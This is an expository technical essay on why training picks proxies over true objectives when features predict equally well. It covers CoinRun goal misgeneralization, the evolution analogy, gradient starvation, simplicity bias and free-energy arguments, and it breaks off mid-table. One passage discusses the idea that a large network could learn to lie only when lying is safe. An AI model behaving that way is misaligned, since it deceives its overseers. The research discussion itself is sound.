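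With several traits, the covariance term equals M f, where the vector f contains the slopes of fitness with respect to each trait and the matrix M contains the variances and covariances of the traits in the population. If the population shrinks towards a single point, the slopes become an ordinary gradient, and some other matrix must replace M. Frank calls this matrix the *metric*, because it determines how far a given slope moves each trait. In natural selection the metric reflects the variation that exists, so a population in which every animal has the same tail cannot evolve a different tail by selection alone. Plain gradient descent has a constant metric that treats every parameter alike.

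This can matter when two policies tie. For example, a population might be 10 per cent coin-seekers, 50 per cent right-goers and 40 per cent policies that miss the coin, with returns of 1, 1 and 0. In one round of selection, each type reproduces in proportion to its return. For comparison, Barzdukas and colleagues' weighted mixture of policies starts with the same weights and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

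| | Coin-seekers | Right-goers | Miss the coin | Right-goers per coin-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| After one round of selection | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 5.0 |
| After one gradient step | 10.1% | 59.3% | 30.6% | 5.9 |

Selection preserves the ratio between the tied policies, while gradient ascent shifts it towards the one that was already more common. The rewards are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from how each process turns a reward into a change.

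Frank's mathematics cannot show that training selects for one trait rather than another. He describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, because it follows from rearranging the definition of a change in an average. A trait's covariance with fitness depends only on which individuals have the trait, so it corresponds to selection *of* the trait rather than selection *for* it. In CoinRun training, for example, "touches the coin" and "reaches the right-hand end" have the same covariance with reward.

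Having a real population can matter in other ways too. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an agent that can either complete a task or obey a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards the task and in the rest it rewards conduct, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. If every copy chooses the task, the whole line dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. If a fraction p choose the task, long-run growth depends on

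0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.8. Yet a single copy that follows this mixture is rewarded only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always chooses the task. Gradient ascent on one network's average reward would push p towards 1. The result depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on unrewarded copies leaving no descendants. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, and they caution that these do not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

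### The evolution analogy

These differences matter because natural selection is the best-known example of a process that shaped minds by one criterion and produced minds with other aims. Yudkowsky and Soares use it this way in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but people don't eat as part of a plan to have more children. They like sweet food, and sweetness was a good sign of nutrition when their ancestors were foraging. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* recounts that people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

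To explain how this happened, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an ordinary squirrel with an imaginary one. The ordinary squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and may not know that this will provide food later. The imaginary squirrel wants only to pass on its genes, and hides nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. It would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating and how they are connected, and squirrels had to survive winters long before such a brain could evolve. Similarly, it was easier for evolution to connect the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system than to build in a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to build whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, even if this leaves the system with an unintended drive.

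An online essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, sets out the argument in three steps: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and so AIs will not want to minimise theirs. It objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to fail to adopt. The essay accepts that the argument survives this objection, because it can be restated in terms of a loss function without giving evolution any goals. But the restated argument generalises from one case. Human history shows that training by one criterion can produce a mind that pursues others, but not how often this happens.

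Human evolution also wasn't a choice between two equally rewarded objectives, as CoinRun was, because presumably no early population contained animals that sought genetic fitness as such. Evolution favored animals with a taste for sugar over animals without one. That taste never competed on equal terms with a desire to spread one's genes, so its success can't show which of two equally rewarded objectives a learner would acquire if both were available. Unlike the brains of early animals, a language model trained on text about biology can already represent genetic fitness.

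Yudkowsky and Soares discuss other differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement. The human genome has to produce a whole brain from about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent works on the network directly, calculating for each batch of text how a small change in each of billions or trillions of parameters would affect the predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does.

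Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the genome's small size helps to explain human honesty. On their account, our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Genes that made people care about honesty were a compact way to make them look honest. A large network, however, has room for such a guide. An honest agent and one that lies only when it is safe behave alike wherever lying is unsafe, so the proposal concerns what favors one over the other when their behavior is the same. It is plausible but hard to test, and it weakens the case for using human evolution to predict what networks will learn. If gradient descent selects differently between objectives that produce the same behavior, the human taste for sugar is weak evidence about which proxy a network will learn. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves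 recommend using biological analogies with care.

### Training as selective breeding

Several critics reply that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which of them reproduce. AI developers choose the data and rewards, test the model in situations they have constructed, and retrain it if they dislike the result. Human evolution had no such guidance, so on this view the breeding of dogs is a better analogy than the evolution of humans, who are indifferent to genetic fitness. People turned wolves into animals that rarely attack their owners. Gradient descent might do better still, because it adjusts every parameter directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear.

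Those who think evolution is the better analogy reply that selection controls only what the selector can detect. A tiger's orange coat hides it well from deer, which have trouble telling orange from green, but people spot it easily. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted, but the dogs struggle to breathe. Breeders also started with a familiar species, whereas a network starts with random numbers. And no breeder has had to learn how a dog would behave if it were far more powerful than its owner, the sort of change Yudkowsky and Soares fear with AI.

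In Fodor's example, a pigeon breeder wants broad-tailed birds. If her broad-tailed birds are exactly her white ones, she keeps the same birds as someone who wanted white pigeons, so her intention has no effect on the next generation. She can act on it only once she has a broad-tailed brown bird or a narrow-tailed white one. Similarly, the designers of a CoinRun agent can't select for pursuing the coin itself until they build a level with the coin away from its usual place. Breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for repeated rounds of testing and retraining, and it gives good reason for optimism if developers can guess which objectives their data have failed to separate. But it gives no reason to expect training to select the true objective over the proxy in a round where the data still don't separate them.

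### Functions that come from use

A breeder's intentions may still matter to what a trait is *for*, even if they do not affect which birds she keeps. Philosophers face this question when they ask what a network's internal states represent. An influential approach borrows from the teleological theories applied to the frog, on which a state represents whatever training selected it to carry information about. Functions that derive from a causal history in this way are called *etiological* functions. The frog problem recurs in CoinRun, where the coin was always beside the end wall during training. If a group of units responds to the sight of the wall, the training history seems to fit both "wall here" and "coin here".

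*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes defining functions by use instead of training history. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its meaning.) A system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A part of the system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F.

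Under the proposal, parts of a large network can have functions based on engineers' intentions, even though the engineers usually don't know what those parts do. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals contributed to that by forming those structures, so on this account forming them was the minerals' function.

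Etiological and deployment functions both allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, because both set a standard that a part can fail to meet. The argument for preferring deployment functions is that they suit the explanations researchers want. Researchers who study a network's internals usually hope to predict its failures or improve its performance at its present task, which may be quite different from the task it was trained on.

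This works well for someone repairing a system in ordinary use. But in CoinRun, the function of the units that respond to the wall would depend on who was using the agent. Their function would be to show where the coin is if a team used the agent to collect coins in levels where the coin is always at the end, and to show where the level ends if the team wanted to reach the end. This is less troubling than the similar result for frogs, because artefacts, unlike frogs, have users with purposes.

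The case is harder if the first team starts using the agent in levels where the coin is in the middle. The units no longer help to collect coins, so on a strict reading of the definition they lose their function. But a part without a function cannot malfunction, and the team would want to say that the units now misrepresent where the coin is. The account could avoid this by basing function on what the units contribute in normal conditions, but it would then need a criterion for which levels are normal. A deployment function also doesn't predict behaviour, because the team can give the agent the function of collecting coins by using it for that purpose, without knowing where it will run when the coin moves.

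## How gradient descent divides credit between equally predictive features

In the miniature CoinRun agent, gradient descent raised the weights on the terrain and the coin by equal amounts, because both inputs had the same value on every training level. Features in real data differ in size and in how much computation a network needs to extract them, so gradient descent divides the credit between them unequally, even if each feature predicts the right answer perfectly.

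### A linear example

Suppose a network has to output t, which is 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the rest. It receives a plain input, equal to t, and a scaled input, equal to kt for some fixed positive k. Either input would be enough to solve the task. With weights w₁ and w₂ the output is w₁t + w₂kt, and since t² = 1, the squared loss is

J = ½(1 − w₁ − kw₂)²

The error is e = 1 − w₁ − kw₂. Each step of gradient descent adds εe to w₁ and εke to w₂, where ε is the learning rate. The weight on the scaled input, w₂, therefore grows k times as fast as w₁, and each unit of w₂ moves the output k times as far.

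If both weights start at zero, w₂ is always k times w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + kw₂ = 1, so training ends at

(w₁, w₂) = (1, k)/(1 + k²)

The scaled input then contributes kw₂ = k²/(1 + k²) of the output, which is half at k = 1 and 90 per cent at k = 3. Suppose the k = 3 network is given a new case in which the plain input is 1 and the scaled input is −3, so they indicate opposite answers. The output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the same sign as the scaled input.

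Many other weights give zero loss, including (1, 0), which ignores the scaled input. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) proves that for linear problems of this kind, gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The solution depends on the starting weights. With k = 1 and starting weights of (0.6, 0), the difference between the weights never changes, as in the miniature CoinRun agent, so training ends at (0.8, 0.2). For other values of k, kw₁ − w₂ stays constant instead. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the general rule that, in linear regression, gradient descent doesn't change the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training outputs.

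| k | Starting weights | Final weights | Share of the output from the scaled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 20% |
| 3 | (0.6, 0) | (0.64, 0.12) | 36% |

In the last row, a head start for the plain input outweighs the threefold size of its rival.

Engineers often add a small penalty on squared weights, which can erase a head start. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent then ends close to the smallest-weight solution from any starting point, though this may take a long time. If the penalty is (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and k = 1, each step multiplies the difference between the weights by 1 − ελ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the network fits the data almost perfectly after 30 steps but needs about 700 to halve the head start, so most of it will remain if engineers stop training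 when the loss levels off.

The division of credit also depends on the training algorithm. *Blockwise Adaptivity* (2019) contrasts plain gradient descent with adaptive methods such as Adam, which lead to solutions whose largest weight is small. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the linear example, this cancels the factor k in the gradient. Both weights start at zero, so they grow equally and, when k = 3, end at 0.25. The scaled input is larger, so it still contributes 75 per cent of the output, compared with 90 per cent under plain gradient descent.

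### Why deeper networks sharpen the contest

In a deep network, a signal passes through several weights, and its effect on the output depends on their product. Suppose each input has its own path with two weights, both equal to u, so its effective weight is w = u². Changing one weight alters the product in proportion to the other, so a path with larger weights also receives larger gradients. For small steps and an input of size 1, w grows at a rate proportional to 2we, where e is the error (target minus output). Because this rate is proportional to w, two inputs of equal size keep the ratio of their effective weights, not the difference, constant during training. With three weights per path, the ratio of the larger effective weight to the smaller one increases as they grow.

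The table follows two equally large inputs whose effective weights start at 0.06 and 0.01, with equal weights along each path:

| Weights on each path | Final weight of the stronger path | Final weight of the weaker path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.034 |

A head start of 0.05 hardly matters in the shallow network, but in the network with three weights per path it decides almost everything.

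The size of the starting weights can also affect how credit is divided. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes a type of two-layer linear network in which very large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and very small ones to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example with k = 3, the smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, ⅓), where the scaled input contributes all of the output instead of 90 per cent.

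In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues call training from a large starting scale the *kernel regime* and training from a small one the *rich regime*. Other choices can also move a network between the two. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), making the network m times wider has the same effect as multiplying the starting scale by √m. The same paper reports that in classification, very long training eventually leads to the rich regime from any starting scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that starting the layers at unequal sizes pushes the network towards the kernel regime. So two teams with the same data could end up with networks that divide credit differently because one team built a wider network or trained for longer.

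These results concern linear networks, but something similar happens in nonlinear ones. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes networks that take two inputs, such as a coloured and a grey picture of the same digit. In some runs, the two inputs were identical, yet many networks still relied on one and ignored the other. Because both inputs carried the same information, this preference must have come from chance, such as the random starting weights. When the two inputs were different, networks tended to prefer the same one across runs.

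A network can learn the less useful of two inputs first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses networks that combine two sensors and start with weights near zero. These networks learn one sensor before the other, and which comes first depends on the statistics of the data. In a toy task, the sensor learned first reduced the loss by less than the one learned second.

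*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) compares learning in a family of gated linear networks to a race between pathways, in which pathways that serve more purposes learn faster. By the same logic, a network could learn a proxy faster than the true objective if the proxy helps with many training tasks and the objective matters in only one, though the paper does not prove this.

### Gradient starvation

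In the linear example, every update is proportional to the error, so learning from one input reduces the error left to drive learning from the other. If k rises from 1 to 3, the plain input's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though that input is just as reliable as before.

Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two labels, the update from a training example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. That probability starts at about 0.5. Once the network has learned to use one feature well enough to lower it to 0.01, the example contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning any other feature.

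The miniature CoinRun agent behaves the same way. When it goes right with probability p and earns a reward, the update to each weight is proportional to 1 − p. If the terrain alone has already raised p to 0.98, each further coin adds very little to the weight on the coin.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In its example with pictures of cats and dogs, a network learned to use brightness and failed to learn rarer features such as whiskers.

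In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea by defining one feature as starving another if increasing the strength of the first reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. A feature's strength is roughly how far the network's outputs move when training changes the parameters in the direction associated with that feature. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on the weights, and training examples that mix the two features slightly.

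They also demonstrated it with points on a plane. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, Adam and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

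*Spectral decoupling* penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature, so some error remains for learning the others. One test used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training pictures, depending on the batch of data, but in only 10 per cent of test pictures. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test pictures, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent.

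Both networks scored 9.4 per cent on blank pictures that had only the misleading colour, so the network with spectral decoupling had learned both the colour and the shapes. The experiment is limited evidence about equally predictive features, because colour was the better predictor in training and the ordinary network could be expected to use it. All the methods in this comparison also used the test data to choose their settings, which designers could not do if they didn't know how the proxy would fail.

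Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every game with a red arrow. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows. Their concern is that once the network has learned to do this, there is no error left from which it could learn chess, not that it learns about the arrows at all.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

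If learning one feature early can limit how well a network learns the others, it helps to predict which feature that will be. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a good clue in untrained networks. They generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network's upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

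They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the features predicted the label perfectly. After training with colour and shape, the classifier could identify colour almost perfectly, but at some layers it identified shape less well than before training. After training with shape and texture, it identified shape better. The order was the same for AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks.

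A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Hermann and Lampinen separately tested which features a network uses. They trained it on strings of 32 bits. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1 and needs more than one layer. To measure how much the network used one feature, they made the other uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label in only 80 per cent of cases and the hard feature matched it in 90 per cent.

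In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. They trained networks on 3,200 artificial cases with two features, and made one feature more available by scaling it up. When both features matched the label 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the larger feature was 64 times the size of the other but matched the label only 85 per cent of the time, the networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias.

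Linear networks were almost unbiased in these experiments, which seems to contradict the linear example above. But Hermann and colleagues gave each feature its own noise, so only one weighting of the features fits best. If one feature becomes three times larger, a linear model can compensate with a weight three times smaller. In the noise-free example, many weightings fit equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the features' sizes. A linear model that is almost unbiased between noisy features can therefore still strongly favor one when noise-free features predict the training labels equally well.

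They also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks with a common type of nonlinear unit. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on it. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85 per cent to μ = 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The rule predicts which feature the network favours but gives little indication of how strongly, and its derivation relies on several approximations.

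In images, a feature's size is the number of pixels it covers. When Hermann and colleagues drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network relied more on the larger one, even when its colour predicted the label less well. They also used photographs of birds against backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. Networks classified birds on the wrong background more accurately if the training images had larger birds, or backgrounds with patches or colour removed. If reinforcement learning works similarly, an agent is less likely to rely on a coin that covers a few pixels than on a wall that runs from the top to the bottom of the screen.

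Researchers still disagree about how to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposals, including how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network and how slowly the feature varies across inputs. Its own experiments use the parity of k bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and treat parity over more bits as less available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rises as a shortcut becomes more strongly correlated with the true label, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. The paper's measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another. Designers can use such measures to guess which proxies to worry about, but may miss some.

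### Which cue networks adopt when several fit perfectly

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted a card-sorting test from neuroscience to study cues that are equally predictive. They trained networks to sort pictures of simple objects into three classes. In every training picture, the object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same class. In the test pictures, the cues indicated different classes. A small blue triangle, for example, might belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so the network's answer showed which cue it had learned.

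Three kinds of network, each trained ten times from different random starting weights, all relied on colour. Their accuracy was near 100 per cent when the correct answer was the one that colour indicated. Two of them scored only 33.3 per cent on the other cues, as a network that uses colour alone must. The third, ResNet20, also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation. When colour was left out, the networks relied on size.

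The results were less extreme on photographs of faces, where networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, but no cue dominated completely. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy on pictures where the cues agreed, so the networks probably also relied on a cue that nobody had labelled. Designers who compare the true objective only with the proxy they have thought of could likewise miss another proxy.

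The small variation between runs suggests that random starting weights rarely give a difficult cue enough of a head start. Scimeca and colleagues tested larger head starts by first training networks on pictures that separated the cues, which produced, for example, a network that followed shape. They then changed its weights by a random amount and retrained it on pictures where all the cues agreed. It kept following shape after small changes but moved towards colour after larger ones. A network that started out following colour returned to colour even after large changes. As in the linear example, an initial preference persisted if it was strong enough, which is why earlier training on other data can also matter.

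A cue's complexity can be estimated from the size of the smallest network that can learn it. In one study, colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while a network with 273,000 was still too small for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. The study's proposed explanation is that more parameter settings produce simple solutions than complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a related view that the preference comes from how a network's parameters encode functions and would exist without gradient descent.

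*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) found an even stronger preference for the simple feature. In its artificial data, every feature predicted the label perfectly. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the two classes, but the classes alternated in five bands along each complex feature, so a network needed several cut-offs. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of all the complex features between cases, and the networks still ranked the cases as well as before. When they shuffled the simple feature instead, performance fell to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one, although the networks easily learned the complex features when the simple one was absent.

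A theorem about a smaller case shows why this might happen. The simple feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The complex feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. At the start of training, raising a weight on the complex feature helps on examples where the feature is 1 but hurts equally on those where it is −1, so the gradients almost cancel. A weight on the simple feature helps on every example. The loss falls to zero once the correct answer leads by a fixed margin, and the simple feature produces that margin before the weights on the complex feature have moved much.

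*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) has since proved a similar preference for data that no straight line can separate. It also suggests that training until the loss is extremely small may make the preference stronger.

In another test by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, the networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable. It allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100 per cent, but the networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new cases. The few training cases that distinguished the simple feature from the complex ones did not change which one the networks used.

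### Whether the easier feature always wins

These artificial datasets have an unusually large gap between easy and hard features, and recent work disputes one of the best-known results. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined each picture of a handwritten 0 to a small photograph of a car, and each 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the images by digit and did not use the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

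*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that networks generally attend to the photographs. It treats the strongest directions in a network's weights as the network's most important features. The two findings may be compatible, since a network could contain information about the vehicle that has too little influence to change its answer when the digit indicates a different one. If so, the network's answers would show that the digit controls its behaviour, but examining its weights could also reveal vehicle information that further training could build on.

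A network can also learn to use the harder feature if the easier one is sometimes misleading. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes networks that preferred a low-level pattern to a more abstract symbol when both were equally present. The symbol took far longer to learn when it was the only cue. After the experimenters added false examples of the low-level pattern, the networks used the symbol too.

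*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes a general account of when this happens. It models learning as describing the training data as briefly as possible, counting the length of both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes longer to state, but with enough data its better predictions can make the total description shorter. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order that this model predicts. If the simple rule already fits every training case, a complex rule cannot shorten the total, however much data there is.

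## Simplicity and the number of networks that fit

Gradient descent can favour a feature because it is large or easy to extract, and it may also favour a rule because more parameter settings produce that rule. If far more of the settings that fit the training data make an agent go right than make it seek the coin, training that ends at one of them more or less at random will usually produce an agent that goes right.

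The miniature CoinRun agent illustrates this if we give it a second sign of the terrain, such as a view of the end wall. It then has weights a and b on the terrain and c on the coin. We draw all three from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep only the draws that add up to 4, the sum at which the earlier agents went right with probability 0.98. If the coin is then moved to the left, an agent still favours going right whenever a + b is larger than c. In the draws we keep, c has a mean of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3, so 79 per cent of the agents favour going right. With only one terrain weight, exactly half do. All these agents do equally well in training, and most favour going right only because there are more ways to build an agent that does.

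Gradient descent also produces 79 per cent right-goers here if its starting weights are drawn from the same bell curve. It adds equal amounts to all three weights until they sum to 4, and the resulting weights have the same distribution as the draws that remained. In larger networks, the two distributions may differ.

### How probability falls with complexity

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what networks compute when their parameters are random and they have had no training. Their smallest network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave a single 0 or 1 as output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up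 twice. But in samples of up to ten billion parameter settings, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r)

On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly one can describe an object:

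P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the probability, so twenty extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. A simple function can still be rare, because its probability may be far below the bound, but a random setting of the parameters usually gives a function whose probability is close to the bound. The bound applies if the rule that turns parameters into functions is simple and many settings give the same function. It describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a network has one.

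Ideally, K(f) would be the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the outputs, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. No procedure can calculate this for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings made largely of repeated patterns. A function's probability also fell as the smallest logical formula for it grew, and as its output became more sensitive to changes in the input, by two measures of sensitivity. These complexity measures broadly agree, but they differ in which regularities they detect. A larger image network with random parameters showed a similar relation between probability and complexity in the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs.

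"Simple" therefore describes a network's outputs over a list of inputs, and whether those outputs count as simple depends on the measure. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, so perfect chess has low Kolmogorov complexity. But no practical network could do that search, and one that plays well needs a lot of machinery. So a goal that takes few words to state may be hard for a network to pursue.

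An online post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies the idea of volume to CoinRun. It suggests that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end", and so leaves more of them free. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to hit the surface. The post notes that policies, rather than goals, occupy parameter space, and assumes that simple goals usually allow simple policies. Its comparison also depends on how the goals are worded, since "go to the coin" is as short as "go to the end".

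More training data of the same kind does not change the relative probability of two functions that both fit it. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each function after training is its probability in an untrained network divided by the total for all functions that fit. That total is the same for both, so if random networks compute one function a thousand times as often as the other, it remains a thousand times as probable after training.

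### Free energy

This calculation assumes that a function either fits the data exactly or is excluded. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* also covers cases where one solution fits slightly worse than another. It describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and, after n samples, multiplies each by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss per sample. To compare two regions of parameter space, one adds up the probability in each.

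The *free energy* F of a region is minus the logarithm of that total, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give Watanabe's formula, whose main terms are

F = nL + λ ln n

Here L is the loss of the best setting in the region and λ is the region's effective complexity, called the *local learning coefficient*. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the maximum allowed loss gets closer to L. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the volume of settings whose loss is within c of L is roughly proportional to c^λ. If the loss in the three-parameter example grows with the square of the distance from the surface or line, λ is ½ for the surface and 1 for the line.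 Making c a hundred times smaller then leaves a tenth of the volume around the surface and a hundredth of the volume around the line.

The second term of the formula follows from this. After n samples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest loss keep much of their probability. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ ln n.

Suppose a proxy and the true objective give the same loss, but λ is lower by 2 for the proxy. After a million samples, the proxy's free energy is lower by 2 ln(1,000,000), or 27.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The region around the proxy is then e^27.6 times as probable as the region around the true objective, or about a trillion times. Now suppose that a few distinguishing cases raise the proxy's average loss by 0.00001 per sample:

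| Samples | Proxy's advantage from lower complexity | Proxy's disadvantage from higher loss | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.4 nats | 0.1 nats | Proxy |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 nats | 10 nats | Proxy |
| 10,000,000 | 32.2 nats | 100 nats | True objective |

The true objective overtakes the proxy at about three million samples, because the penalty for the proxy's extra loss grows in proportion to n, while its advantage from simplicity grows only with the logarithm of n. If no case separates the two objectives, the proxy stays ahead, and each tenfold increase in data adds another 4.6 nats to its advantage. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the starting probabilities, which can matter when n is small. The example also assumes that the proxy is simpler. If the true objective had both the lower λ and the lower loss, it would be ahead at every sample size.

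### Whether gradient descent favours larger regions

Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. One answer is the *volume hypothesis*, which in its simplest form holds that training tends to find the kind of solution that occupies most of the region of parameter space where the network fits the data.

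The best evidence that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches). They typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each pattern of answers on a set of test cases appeared. They estimated the Bayesian probability of the same patterns with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the patterns that gradient descent found most often generally had high Bayesian probability. Changing the training algorithm or batch size made smaller differences. However, the test cases were ordinary ones from the same datasets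 as the training examples, so the study does not show which of two objectives a network would follow where they disagree.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until a network made no training errors, and compared the resulting networks with ones trained by gradient descent. The randomly drawn networks did worse on new cases. But drawing weights at random quickly becomes impractical as the data grow, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that these experiments used at most 32 training examples.

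Pakman and colleagues studied up to 600 examples by using a method from statistical physics to estimate how many parameter settings reach each level of test accuracy. To make this possible, they used small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. On handwritten digits, their basic network gave these results:

| Training examples | Typical network that fits, chosen at random | Network trained by gradient descent |
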